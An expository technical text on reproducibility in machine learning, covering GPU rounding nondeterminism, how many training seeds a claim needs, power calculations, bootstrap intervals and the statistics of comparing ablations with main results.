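Two runs on a GPU can end with different scores even if the code, data and seed are the same. This nondeterminism starts with computers rounding after every addition, which means the order of the additions can change the total.

In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show how the order of addition can change a result in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. BF16 has no number between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first, and then 1, gives a result that rounds up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives a result that rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that still gives 1 after rounding.

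A GPU divides long sums among many parallel threads. In some kernels (GPU routines), each thread adds its part to the total as soon as it finishes, so the order of addition depends on timing. Libraries may also time several kernels at the start of a run and keep the fastest, which can differ between runs. If several processes load data in parallel, the training examples can arrive in a different order even with a fixed seed.

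Changing the GPU model adds further differences. Libraries choose different kernels for different GPUs, and the units that multiply matrices round in undocumented ways that vary between GPU generations. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran the same search for the fastest kernel on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The search gave the same kernel settings on all three GPUs for only three of nine typical matrix sizes.

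Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, made an early measurement of the effect on scores. They trained an image classifier with 36.5 million parameters 16 times on the same type of GPU, with all seeds fixed. Accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. They repeated the experiment with other library versions and with varying seeds. In the sets of 16 runs where this network's accuracy ranged most widely, the standard deviation was 0.7 points with fixed seeds and 0.8 with varying seeds, so fixing the seeds hardly reduced the variation. For a tiny network with 7,206 parameters, fixing the seeds reduced the standard deviation from 2.6 points to under 0.1.

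*Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) summarises later work which similarly found that removing nondeterminism from one part of the system barely reduces the total variation, and that the effects of separate sources are not additive. A likely reason is that training amplifies small differences, so two runs end up about as far apart whether they first differed by a seed or by a rounding error.

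The 2.9-point range does not show that some of Pham and colleagues' models were really better than others. The test set had only 2,500 images, so independent errors of the kind Jordan described could alone produce a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

### How much scores differ between GPU types

Pham and colleagues did not compare GPU models. Bouthillier and colleagues noticed that results differed between GPU models but did not measure by how much.

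Some scores are much less sensitive to GPU type than others. *Brain-Aligned Latent Actions* (2026) trains a robot model to match patterns of brain activity. One similarity score was identical to the last digit on four GPU types, but 2.5% to 8% of 10,240 code assignments for robot images differed between an A30 and an A100. The paper therefore uses one GPU type for its robot comparisons.

Researchers have studied finished language models more thoroughly. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied words ranks first, and all later text builds on that word. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on A100, L40S and H100 GPUs, with each model always picking its most probable next word. Depending on the model and benchmark, 31% to 100% of problems produced different text on at least two of the GPUs.

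Apparent differences between GPUs can also come from the prompt. One of the models automatically received the current date in its prompt, so the prompt changed when an evaluation ran past midnight. This alone created apparent differences on up to 37.6% of problems, until Cooper and colleagues kept the date constant.

Different text often leads to the same score. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) ran a small language model on two Nvidia GPUs of the same generation, an RTX 5090 and an RTX PRO 6000. The output differed in about 58% of calls in the main experiments, but accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point. All nine conclusions that the paper rechecked stayed the same.

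The effect is larger for models that write long chains of reasoning, especially on short tests. Yuan and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model in 12 set-ups, combining two GPU types, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes (how many problems the model processes at once). The model always picked its most probable next word. In BF16, the standard deviation of accuracy across set-ups was 9.15 points on the 30 problems of AIME'24 and 1.04 points on the 500 problems of MATH500. The AIME'24 figure is about the most that independent successes on 30 problems could produce, so changing the set-up was much like drawing a new random set of answers. Both figures combine all three changes, and Yuan and colleagues found no clear pattern in how each one affected accuracy.

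Averaging many answers reduces the variation between set-ups. Yuan and colleagues had models choose words at random and averaged 64 attempts at AIME'24. The standard deviation across six set-ups was below 0.9 points for all four models tested. These set-ups differed in the number of GPUs and the batch size but not in GPU type.

Changing the inference engine, the software that runs a trained model, can affect a score far more than changing the seed. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran the same reasoning model on a set of school mathematics problems, with 12 seeds per engine. The model scored 78.47 ± 0.00 with one engine and 61.87 ± 0.00 with another, Ollama. It always picked its most probable word, so the seed had no effect on either score.

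Most of that gap came from hidden settings. By default, Ollama added an extra marker at the start of the prompt and penalised repeated words. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points, and switching off the penalty raised it by 11.7. Smaller numerical differences still moved some scores by up to 3.5 points on a test of 198 questions. Authors rarely give readers enough information to spot these effects. Of 2,257 papers that ran language models locally but released no code, only 36% named the engine.

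### What this means on a mixed cluster

On a heterogeneous cluster, the scheduler may give each run a different type of GPU. If both methods use the GPU types in similar proportions, hardware differences mostly add noise, which averages out over many runs. But if one method ran mostly on A100s and the other mostly on an older model, any effect of the GPU type becomes part of the apparent difference between the methods. More runs with the same imbalance will not remove this bias, which can affect scores as well as run times.

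For training runs, rounding differences between GPU types probably add random variation, as changing the seed does, and favour neither type on average. Systematic differences are more likely when settings change with the hardware. Cooper and colleagues note that on recent Nvidia GPUs, calculations in nominal 32-bit precision often use a format called TF32, which rounds inputs more coarsely. GPUs from before 2020 lack this format, so the same code can run at different precision on two machines. A GPU with less memory may also force a smaller batch size. The measurements above do not establish that one GPU type consistently gives higher scores, but authors can easily avoid any such bias by dividing each method's runs evenly between GPU types, or by using only one.

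If a finished model always picks the most probable word, repeating a test on the same GPU largely repeats the same rounding errors, so a score that is high by chance stays high. It is safer to evaluate all models on the same GPU type with the same software, and to average many randomly sampled answers on short tests.

### The price of deterministic settings

Frameworks such as PyTorch have settings that select deterministic kernels, but *EigenAI* (2026) points out that these settings cover only some operations. Bouthillier and colleagues also had to turn off the automatic choice of the fastest kernel and fix the versions of PyTorch and Nvidia's software, but still could not make their image-segmentation task fully reproducible. Pham and colleagues note that running everything on a single processor thread would remove the remaining nondeterminism, but training many models that way would take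 months or years.

Trained language models vary less in their output when they run at higher precision. Yuan and colleagues found that calculating in 32-bit precision reduced the standard deviation on AIME'24 to practically zero, but took twice the memory and time of BF16. They also developed a method that stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit precision. With this method, different set-ups gave different text on fewer than 3.4% of problems.

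Another approach is to use kernels whose results don't depend on how many requests the GPU is processing at once. Cooper and colleagues cite a slowdown of about 20% in matrix multiplication for one set of these kernels. Their results are repeatable on one type of GPU but can still differ on another.

Cooper and colleagues' own kernels go further and perform the additions in the same order on every GPU. With these kernels, the matrix multiplications they tested matched bit for bit on the A100, L40S and H100. Other parts of the model still used hardware-specific kernels, and on one benchmark the H100 produced different text for one problem out of more than a thousand.

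## Why do papers run three, five or ten seeds, and how many does a claim need?

Running three, five or ten seeds is mostly a convention. The number a claim needs depends on the size of the claimed gain relative to the seed-to-seed standard deviation. Reliably detecting a gain of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs of each method, and detecting a gain half that size takes about 63.

### Where the usual numbers come from

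Much of the difference between papers comes from how much computing each run needs. Picard's image classifier trained in 30 seconds, so he could try 10,000 seeds. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained small game-playing agents on a laptop in five or six minutes each and used 30 seeds per agent. At the other extreme, researchers who pretrain large language models often run each configuration once.

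Faster software can let researchers run more seeds. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent must earn rewards while limiting unsafe events such as collisions. The simulation runs on the GPU, and training for 500 million steps on one of the tasks takes 13 minutes. The full evaluation took two weeks on one GPU, and the researchers estimate that an older simulator would have needed close to a year. This speed allowed them to use ten seeds as standard.

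The number of seeds also differs between fields, and fields with noisier scores don't always use more. Scores in reinforcement learning vary widely, but according to Colas and colleagues, every deep reinforcement-learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, as did Henderson and colleagues' own paper. Colas and colleagues also cite an exception, a 2018 paper co-written by Recht that used 100 seeds. Such high counts seem to be rare, and this example is too old to show what authors do now.

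Conference checklists don't settle the number of runs either. Authors using the current NeurIPS checklist state whether their paper reports error bars "suitably and correctly defined" or other appropriate information about statistical significance. They should answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests "at least for the experiments that support the main claims". The checklist has no minimum number of runs, and authors can repeat their main experiments, run each ablation once, and still answer "yes". Its guidance on limitations does include advice to consider the scope of claims based on only a few runs.

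NeurIPS (2021) deliberately asked for little when it introduced the checklist, because it wanted to place a "minimal burden on authors". The separate *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* asks for the exact number of training and evaluation runs but sets no minimum. Reviewers can be more demanding. Krishnamachari lists "How many seeds did you run, and why that many?" among reviewers' most common questions, and recommends at least ten seeds and preferably 30.

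*Opportunities for interpretable statistics for large language models* (2025) is a blog post responding to criticisms of the checklist such as Recht's. It agrees that significance testing is not the answer, but asks what else would keep authors' claims in line with their evidence. That is a fair question, but better-defined error bars still don't tell an author how many runs to do.

### The standard calculation

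Suppose two methods have the same standard deviation across seeds, σ, and researchers run each method n times with independent seeds. Each method's mean score has variance σ²/n. The variances add, so the difference between the means has standard error σ√(2/n).

A two-sided test counts the difference as significant if it is more than z₁₋α/₂ standard errors from zero. If the true difference is Δ, the measured difference will scatter around Δ. For it to pass the threshold with probability 1 − β, Δ must be z₁₋β standard errors above the threshold. This means that Δ ≥ (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β) × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives:

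n ≥ 2σ²(z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² / Δ²

- n is the number of runs of each method.
- σ is the seed-to-seed standard deviation of one method's score.
- Δ is the smallest true difference that the experiment should be able to detect.
- α is the accepted rate of false positives, usually 0.05. A standard normal variable stays below z₁₋α/₂ with probability 1 − α/2, and for α = 0.05 this value is 1.96.
- β is the probability of missing a true difference of size Δ, so 1 − β is the power. Researchers often choose a power of 80%, for which z₁₋β is 0.84.

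With these usual choices, the formula comes to about 16 × (σ/Δ)². Halving the difference therefore quadruples the number of runs.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) applies the formula to language models trained on tasks with automatically checked answers. The measured standard deviation between seeds was about five percentage points. With that much noise, a gain of 5 points needs 16 seeds per method, a gain of 3 needs 44, and a gain of 2 needs 99. Verma concludes that most small gains reported in this field rest on too few seeds, including most of the book's own from before Verma did this calculation. The book does not survey papers to support this, but the conclusion is plausible if other set-ups are as noisy and papers use one to three seeds.

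The σ in the formula has to be measured across separate training runs. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints (saved versions of the model) within one run, or the uncertainty from a limited number of test questions. Either could be much smaller than the standard deviation between seeds, which would make a handful of runs look sufficient.

In one of the book's captions, a 5-point gain with three seeds is described as defensible, but in the accompanying table it is labelled only "suggestive". The table is closer to the truth, because with three runs of each method and a standard deviation of 5 points, a t-test would detect a true 5-point gain only about 16% of the time.

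Small experiments also exaggerate the gains they detect. If the sample standard deviations are close to 5 points, a difference between two groups of three runs has to reach about 11 points to be significant. A method that is truly 5 points better can pass this test only if the measured gain is more than twice the true gain. With ten runs of each method, the threshold is about 4.7 points.

A paper that makes several comparisons needs more runs, because each comparison is another chance of a false positive. The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues describe, divides the significance threshold α by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, detecting a 5-point gain takes 27 runs instead of 16.

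Researchers can also reduce σ. In Verma's experiments, storing the model's weights in a 4-bit format called NF4 cut σ to about a third, which reduced the number of seeds needed for one claim from 56 to about 7. Strictly, such a result applies only to models trained in that format. A larger test set may be a better option, since Jordan found that most variation between well-trained classifiers comes from chance successes on individual test examples. Where that is true, four times as many test examples would halve σ and cut the number of runs needed to a quarter. Scoring extra examples usually takes far less computation than training another model.

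### Choosing the number from a pilot experiment

Colas and colleagues brought this kind of calculation to deep reinforcement learning in their 2018 tutorial. Their main example compared two variants of DDPG on the HalfCheetah running task, one that explored by adding noise to its actions and one that explored by adding noise to its network's parameters. In a pilot with five runs of each, the second led by 1,382 points, but Welch's t-test gave p = 0.1.

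They then calculated that, with five runs of each variant, the test had a 51% chance of missing a true difference of 1,382 points. With ten runs of each, the chance fell to 19%. When they repeated the experiment with ten runs of each, they found a significant difference.

These percentages are for a one-sided test, which has a lower threshold because it is used to detect only a gain. The p-value of 0.1, however, matches a two-sided test. By the same method, a two-sided test would miss the difference about 68% of the time with five runs and 31% with ten, so even ten runs would give less than the usual 80% power.

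Using the pilot's own result as Δ is also risky, because the pilot may overestimate the difference and so make the main experiment too small. With five runs of each variant, the 95% interval for the difference is about −360 to 3,130 points. Krishnamachari recommends using the smallest improvement the researcher would care about, which doesn't depend on luck in the pilot.

Colas and colleagues give several warnings about the assumptions behind the calculation:

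- A standard deviation from five runs is on average about 6% too low, and an underestimate of 40% is not unusual. For a true difference of 0.9σ, an error that large would lead a researcher to plan seven runs when 17 are needed.
- The t-test assumes roughly normal scores, but their DDPG scores seemed to have two peaks. This may be why the test's false-positive rate was slightly above 5%.
- A bootstrap test, which resamples the observed runs, produced about 10% false positives with five runs per group. They advise against using it with fewer than 20.

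They recommend at least 20 runs of each algorithm in the pilot, a significance level below 0.05, and more runs in the main experiment than the formula requires. The advice is sound, but such a pilot would be larger than most of the experiments it is meant to improve. Researchers who can't run one that large could take σ from an earlier study that used many seeds on the same benchmark with a similar training recipe.

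### Why three runs are worse than the formula suggests

The formula treats σ as known, but authors usually estimate it from the same few runs they use for the mean. The next table shows the effect of estimating it when scores are normally distributed; s is the sample standard deviation.

| Runs | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | ± 8.98s | 0.45s to 32s |
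| 3 | ± 2.48s | 0.52s to 6.3s |
| 5 | ± 1.24s | 0.60s to 2.9s |
| 10 | ± 0.72s | 0.69s to 1.8s |
| 20 | ± 0.47s | 0.76s to 1.5s |

Going from three runs to ten makes the standard error 1.8 times smaller. The interval for the mean becomes 3.5 times narrower, because the t multiplier also falls from 4.30 to 2.26. The interval for the standard deviation comes from the chi-squared distribution, which describes how (n − 1)s²/σ² varies from one sample to the next.

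This uncertainty makes a pilot with three runs almost useless for planning. Suppose the pilot's results have a standard deviation of 5 points and the researcher wants to detect a 5-point gain. The formula gives 16 runs of each method. But the true standard deviation could be anywhere from 2.6 to 31 points, and the number of runs needed depends on its square, so it could be anywhere from 5 to about 620. A ten-run pilot with the same standard deviation narrows the range to between 8 and 53 runs.

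Three runs can also agree by luck. If scores are normally distributed, the standard deviation from three runs is less than half the true value 22% of the time, compared with 9% for five runs and about 1% for ten. A reader who sees a very small "±" after three runs can't tell whether the method is stable or the runs happened to agree.

NeurIPS prefers that authors report a "2-sigma" error bar rather than state a 96% interval if they have not checked that the errors are normal. An interval of two standard errors on each side of the mean contains the true value about 95% of the time with many runs, but only 88% with five runs and 82% with three, even if the scores are normally distributed.

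The seed-count formula has the same problem when its answer is very small. For a difference of three standard deviations, it gives two runs per method, but a t-test on that many runs would detect the difference only about 40% of the time. Reaching 80% takes four runs per method. When the formula gives 16, the error is minor, since a t-test needs 17.

### How intervals narrowed in a 20-seed experiment

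To check how many seeds their benchmark needs, Tomilin and colleagues trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of eight tasks. They calculated the 95% interval for the final score using different numbers of seeds and expressed its half-width as a percentage of the mean. The half-width, averaged over tasks, algorithms, rewards and costs, was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

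Much of this early narrowing probably comes from the t multiplier. Going from two seeds to three reduces the standard error by only 18%, but it reduces the multiplier from 12.7 to 4.3. With three seeds, the algorithms' intervals overlapped during most of training, and the experiment could not establish their order.

On two of the eight tasks, reaching for a target with a robot arm and pushing a block, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to give similar results. A researcher who had run only those three seeds could not have told from the interval that more seeds would reveal a wider spread.

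Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for their main results, though they think going beyond five helps little on most tasks. Whether five are enough depends on the claim. If two algorithms have similar means, each with a confidence interval of ±22%, the interval for their difference is about ±31% of the mean, so smaller differences can't be distinguished from noise. If scores are normally distributed, ten seeds should narrow the ±22% to about ±13%.

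The number of seeds needed also differs between tasks. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on two navigation tasks but about 30% on three harder tasks, where agents sometimes failed to learn anything useful. A benchmark that uses the same number of seeds for every task will measure some tasks more precisely than necessary and others not precisely enough.

### When the money is better spent elsewhere

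Researchers with a fixed budget have a good argument for running few seeds. Extra seeds only make the estimate for one configuration on one task more precise, and imprecision in that estimate may not be the largest source of doubt.

Hyperparameters can matter more than the number of seeds. Tomilin and colleagues changed one setting that limits how far the agent's policy can move in each update. On the block-pushing task, this raised the rewards of three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, above that of an algorithm that had previously beaten them. Running more seeds at the old setting would not have revealed this.

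More tasks can also be worth more than more seeds. Suppose a method's true gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of τ, and the gain measured from one pair of runs on one task varies around that task's true gain with a standard deviation of σ. With T tasks and n pairs of runs on each, the variance of the average gain is:

variance = τ²/T + σ²/(T × n)

If the budget fixes T × n, adding tasks shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose τ and σ are both 5 points and the budget allows 60 pairs of runs. Ten seeds on six tasks give a standard error of 2.1 points, three seeds on 20 tasks give 1.3, and one seed on 60 tasks gives 0.9.

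This holds if the claim is about a broad class of tasks, the tasks in the study are a fair sample of that class, and each takes about the same compute. It doesn't help an author who claims a gain on one benchmark. With one seed per task, the author also can't tell whether the method fails on a task or just had a bad run.

Likewise, if the claim is that a method helps at large scale, one run of a large model may be more informative than ten runs of a small one. By the formula, a single run of each method is enough if the gain is at least four standard deviations and σ is known from elsewhere. For Jordan's image classifier, that would be a gain of 0.6 points. But σ can't be estimated from a single large run, and a value measured on a small model may not hold for a large one.

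Reveron-Fonseca measured when extra seeds help and when something else is needed. The study used a task from XLand-MiniGrid, a benchmark that generates a new map from each map number. An agent had 32 steps to find and pick up a red ball on a small grid, and it could see only a few squares at a time. On 64 test maps, an LSTM, which is a network with memory, succeeded in 84.0% of attempts, compared with 58.9% for a simpler network without memory.

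Reveron-Fonseca trained both networks on the same 30 seeds and compared them seed by seed. After training, Reveron-Fonseca reran the test three more times on each network with new random numbers, which separated evaluation noise from real differences between trained networks. The next table shows the estimated number of seeds needed to detect a difference with 80% power when each network is evaluated once.

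| What the study compares | 20-point difference | 10-point difference | 5-point difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final success rate | 3 | 11 | 43 |
| Average success over the whole of training | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Whether the network "acquired" the task | 24 | 93 | 369 |

A network counted as having acquired the task if it reached at least 75% success in two consecutive checks during training. This yes-or-no verdict discards most of the information in the scores, because a network that just misses the threshold counts the same as one that learned nothing. The LSTM acquired the task in 26 of 30 runs and the other network in none, so the variance of the LSTM's verdict is about 0.87 × 0.13, or 0.11. This variance alone explains why detecting a 10-point difference takes more than 90 seeds.

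Reveron-Fonseca estimates that 76% of the variation in the verdict was evaluation noise. Replaying the same saved LSTM networks with new random numbers changed the verdict for eight of the 30 runs. Evaluating each network three times would cut the number of seeds needed from 93 to 46, and the extra evaluations take much less compute than training more networks. For the final success rate, three evaluations would cut the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point difference only from 43 to 36, because most of the variation in that rate is between the trained networks.

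Average success over training needs the fewest seeds, but it depends on both how quickly a network learns and how well it performs at the end, so a 5-point difference in this average isn't necessarily a 5-point difference in final success.

If the claim is about new maps, adding seeds may not be enough. Some maps are harder than others for every network, and with 64 test maps this alone gives the simpler network's average success rate a 95% margin of about ±7.4 points. Reducing that margin to ±5 would take at least 140 maps, however many seeds were run. Part of the effect of the maps cancels in the difference between the networks, so 178 seeds would give that difference a margin of ±5 points for a claim about new maps. A claim about only the 64 test maps would need 21.

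These numbers apply to one task, one training algorithm and two very small networks, so other researchers should not copy them. The smallest are also too low because they rely on the normal approximation. A t-test would need about five seeds, not three, to detect a 20-point difference in final success. Researchers can instead run a small pilot with repeated evaluations to find out whether to add seeds, evaluations or maps.

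### Resampling runs and trimming extremes

Researchers with many tasks and few runs often want one overall score with an interval around it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to produce one. According to Reveron-Fonseca's summary, the paper recommended interval estimates and robust averages when there are only a few runs.

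Their interval comes from a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs with replacement separately for each task and recalculates the overall score each time. The bootstrap has to resample whole runs, because test results from the same trained model are not independent repetitions of the experiment.

The robust average is the interquartile mean. To compute it, the researcher puts all tasks on a common scale, pools the scores from every task and run, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. With 20 tasks and three runs each, the researcher drops 15 scores from each end and averages the middle 30. A few extreme scores can't distort the interquartile mean as they can an ordinary mean. It is also less noisy than a median, which depends on only one or two middle scores.

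With three runs on a single task, the bootstrap's "95%" interval for the mean is far too narrow. A resample consists of the lowest score three times with probability 1/27, or 3.7%. Since this is more than 2.5%, the lower end of the interval is the lowest score, and by the same reasoning the upper end is the highest. If scores are distributed symmetrically, all three fall on the same side of the true mean a quarter of the time, so the interval contains the true mean only 75% of the time.

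Adding tasks helps, but the interval for an overall mean stays too narrow. Resampling n runs gives a variance that is, on average, only (n − 1)/n of the true value, for the same reason that a sample standard deviation is too small when calculated by dividing by n instead of n − 1. With three runs per task, the interval is about 18% too narrow however many tasks there are, and it captures the true value about 89% of the time. With ten runs per task, it captures the true value about 94% of the time.

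Resampling only the runs also treats the tasks as fixed, so the interval describes how the result would change with new seeds on the same tasks. A claim about other tasks requires resampling the tasks as well, which usually gives a wider interval and works poorly with only a handful of tasks.

The interquartile mean discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores, so it does little for three runs on one task, where a quarter is less than one run. Software that rounds down discards nothing and returns the ordinary mean. Even when there are enough scores to trim, the two means may differ little. Across Reveron-Fonseca's 30 seeds, the LSTM led by 25.1 points using the ordinary mean and 24.3 using the interquartile mean.

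Trimming can hide failures, however. If training collapses in one run out of five, the collapsed runs will probably all be in the lowest quarter of scores, and the interquartile mean will leave them out. Someone who plans to train the method once would want to know about them. Krishnamachari recommends treating the crash rate as a result in its own right, and the rate of runs that finish without learning the task should be treated the same way.

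## How can an ablation with fewer seeds be compared with the main results?

Take an invented case. The full method scores 82.0 ± 0.8 over ten seeds, and a version without one component scores 81.0 ± 0.3 over three, where both "±" figures are sample standard deviations. The component seems to be worth one point. Whether that point is statistically significant depends on what the test assumes about the spread between seeds:

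| Assumption | Standard error of the difference | t | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version has the standard deviation of its own runs (Welch's test) | 0.31 | 3.3 | 0.01 |
| Both versions share one standard deviation, estimated from all 13 runs (pooled) | 0.48 | 2.1 | 0.06 |
| Both versions have the main table's standard deviation of 0.8 (borrowed) | 0.53 | 1.9 | 0.09 |

### How three runs decide the verdict

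Welch's test adds the variances of the two means, 0.8²/10 + 0.3²/3 = 0.064 + 0.030, and takes the square root to get a standard error of 0.31 for their difference. If the three ablated runs had also had a standard deviation of 0.8, the second term would have been 0.213 and the standard error 0.53.

The small deviation also lowers the threshold that t has to exceed. The threshold falls as the degrees of freedom rise, which measure how much data the estimate of the spread is based on. Welch's formula gives about 9.8 degrees of freedom here. If the deviation were 0.8 in both groups, it would give 3.3, and p would be about 0.15.

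Yet the standard deviation of 0.3 is a very rough estimate. With three runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation goes from 0.16 to 1.9. If the true value is 0.8, three runs will give 0.3 or less about 13% of the time. Under the usual test for unequal variances, the two deviations would differ significantly only if the three-run figure were below 0.13 or above 1.9.

The pooled test weights each variance by its number of runs minus one, which gives a pooled variance of (9 × 0.8² + 2 × 0.3²)/11 = 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.73. The three ablated runs barely affect this estimate, which is an advantage if both versions have the same spread.

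Pooling is a drawback if the groups' standard deviations differ. Suppose the full method had a standard deviation of 0.3 and the ablated version had 0.8. The pooled test would base most of its estimate of the spread on the full method's ten stable runs and give p ≈ 0.005, while Welch's test would give p ≈ 0.16. Welch's test is therefore a reasonable default for unequal groups. *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, uses it to compare eight runs of a Mamba sequence model with four runs of a version without its convolution layer. But if the two tests disagree as much as they do in this hypothetical case, the author should run more seeds rather than choose a test.

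### When the main table's deviation can be borrowed

Pooling and borrowing are both justified if removing the component leaves the spread between seeds about the same. That condition is most plausible for small changes that don't make training less stable.

In *Gaze World Model*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) present a model that tracks where a person in a video is looking and detects when their gaze moves to a new target. They trained it three times with one term of its training loss and three times without it. The standard deviation of the main detection score was 0.8 points in both cases.

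That makes it fairly safe to use the same standard deviation of 0.8 points for similar ablations with only one run. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. Giving the same loss term ten times as much weight lowered the score by 1.3 points, a drop that noise alone could easily produce. Removing the layers that combine information over time lowered it by 4.8 points, which is probably a real effect even if that version's scores vary somewhat more between runs.

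Removing a component can also change the spread enormously. Babariya (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of Partial Residual Ablations in Pre-LN Transformers*, removed skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, from a language model with 124 million parameters. Each version ran on the same five seeds:

| Version | Validation loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| All skip connections | 4.577 ± 0.012 |
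| Without those around the feed-forward layers | 6.037 ± 0.355 |
| Without those around the attention layers | 7.569 ± 0.001 |

One ablation raised the standard deviation about 30-fold, and the other cut it to about a twelfth. The means differ so much here that using the borrowed standard deviation of 0.012 would not change the conclusion, but it could easily produce a false finding when the difference is small.

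The spread across seeds can differ just as much between training methods. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapts a vision-language model to detect objects in specialised images by training one to three extra input tokens, called a soft prompt. It compares this method with LoRA over three seeds. The standard deviation was 5.64 points for soft prompts and 0.15 for LoRA on one dataset, but 0.92 and 1.84 on another.

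The same caution applies to main tables with unequal run counts. *More* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, averages results over three seeds for its own two 7-billion-parameter models and uses the originally reported values for other methods. Its standard deviations of 0.04 to 0.17 points describe only those two models. A reader who applies them to another method's score assumes that method is equally stable.

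A standard deviation borrowed from the main results should also come from runs on the same hardware and software as the ablation. In an early experiment with a smaller model, Babariya got a loss of 1.600 ± 0.015 over three seeds for one ablation. A repeat with the same seeds on different hardware gave losses of about 2.29, 3.35 and 2.13, and the cause of these higher losses is still unknown. A later sweep of eight seeds gave 1.580 ± 0.003.

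### Comparing on the same seeds

If the three ablated runs use seeds that the full method also used, the author can compare the two versions seed by seed. Suppose that in the invented case the scores on these seeds were:

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 81.1 | 81.4 | 82.1 | 81.53 |
| Ablated version | 80.7 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.00 |
| Difference | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.53 |

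The gap is now about half a point instead of one point, because the full method also scored below its ten-seed mean on these three seeds. Comparing both versions on the same seeds is an improvement if some seeds are hard for both. Otherwise, it only replaces the full method's ten-run mean with a noisier mean of three runs.

The correlation ρ between the two versions' scores on the same seed determines which is the case. If each version has variance σ², the difference on one seed has variance σ² + σ² − 2ρσ². Averaging over n seeds gives:

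variance of the mean difference = 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n

With independent seeds, the variance would be 2σ²/n. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the variance, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it to a tenth. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the estimate less precise.

The difference between three ablated runs and ten main runs can be estimated in two ways. Let σ² be the variance of a single run and ρ the correlation between a main run and an ablated run with the same seed. Using only the three shared seeds gives a variance of 0.67σ²(1 − ρ). Using the ten-seed mean gives σ²/3 + σ²/10 − 2ρσ²/10, or σ²(0.43 − 0.2ρ), since three of the ten main runs share a seed with an ablated run. The two are equal at ρ = 0.5. Below that, the ten-seed mean gives the lower variance, because discarding seven main runs adds more variance than pairing removes.

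Pairing also leaves fewer degrees of freedom for estimating the spread. With three runs of each version, the 5% threshold for t rises from 2.78 to 4.30, so the paired confidence interval is typically narrower only if the correlation ρ between paired runs is above about 0.58. The correlation must exceed about 0.31 with five seeds and about 0.14 with ten.

For the table above, the paired test gives t = 4.0 and p ≈ 0.06. Three differences can agree by luck, just as three scores can, so a very small p-value from three pairs would be as suspect as the 0.3.

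Running ablations on the main table's seeds still makes sense, since it requires nothing extra and allows both comparisons. The author should choose between them before seeing the scores.

The test examples have to match as well. *Phantom Gains* (2026) studies language models that train on their own answers. It had scored seed 0 on a full set of problems but seeds 1 and 2 on only 175 of them, so it rescored seed 0 on the same 175. With a method based on majority voting, the model learned 20 problems and lost 11 on seed 0, learned 19 and lost 29 on seed 1, and learned 18 and lost 24 on seed 2. Since all three seeds were compared on the same problems, the choice of problems did not cause the change from a net gain to a net loss.

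### Does a seed have the same effect on two different networks?

Sharma (2025) measured this correlation in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, using a simulated economy where a government learns tax policy by reinforcement learning. One version of the government could also pay a universal basic income. Both versions ran on the same 22 seeds, with three goals for the government.

The correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 across these goals and two outcomes, output and wealth inequality. At a correlation of 0.9, a paired experiment is as precise as an unpaired one with ten times as many runs. For one of the goals, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039, with a paired 95% interval of −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as unpaired widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

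Sharma suggests that the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes the government settled into, and that adding a basic income only adjusted policy within that regime. If so, the high correlations may not carry over to tasks where training doesn't settle into one of a few distinct outcomes. The study covers one simulator and a change that added a single number to the government's decisions.

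The same seed may give two networks with different architectures the same data order, but it can't give them the same initial weights if the weights differ in number or arrangement. Reveron-Fonseca compares two such networks on the same seeds, so their results may be correlated, but this isn't guaranteed.

The closest evidence suggests that the correlation can vanish even after a small change. Babariya trained small language models that differed only in how many previous tokens each attention layer could use, using the same three seeds for each. Seed 123 gave the lowest loss of the three with 3, 4 or 6 previous tokens but the highest with 1 or 64.

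The average loss across the seven versions that could see at least one previous token was 1.536, 1.538 and 1.537 for the three seeds. The loss of a single version typically had a standard deviation of about 0.007 across seeds, so we would expect the averages to differ this much even if runs sharing a seed were unrelated. The estimated correlation between versions is about zero, but three seeds are too few to rule out a moderate one.

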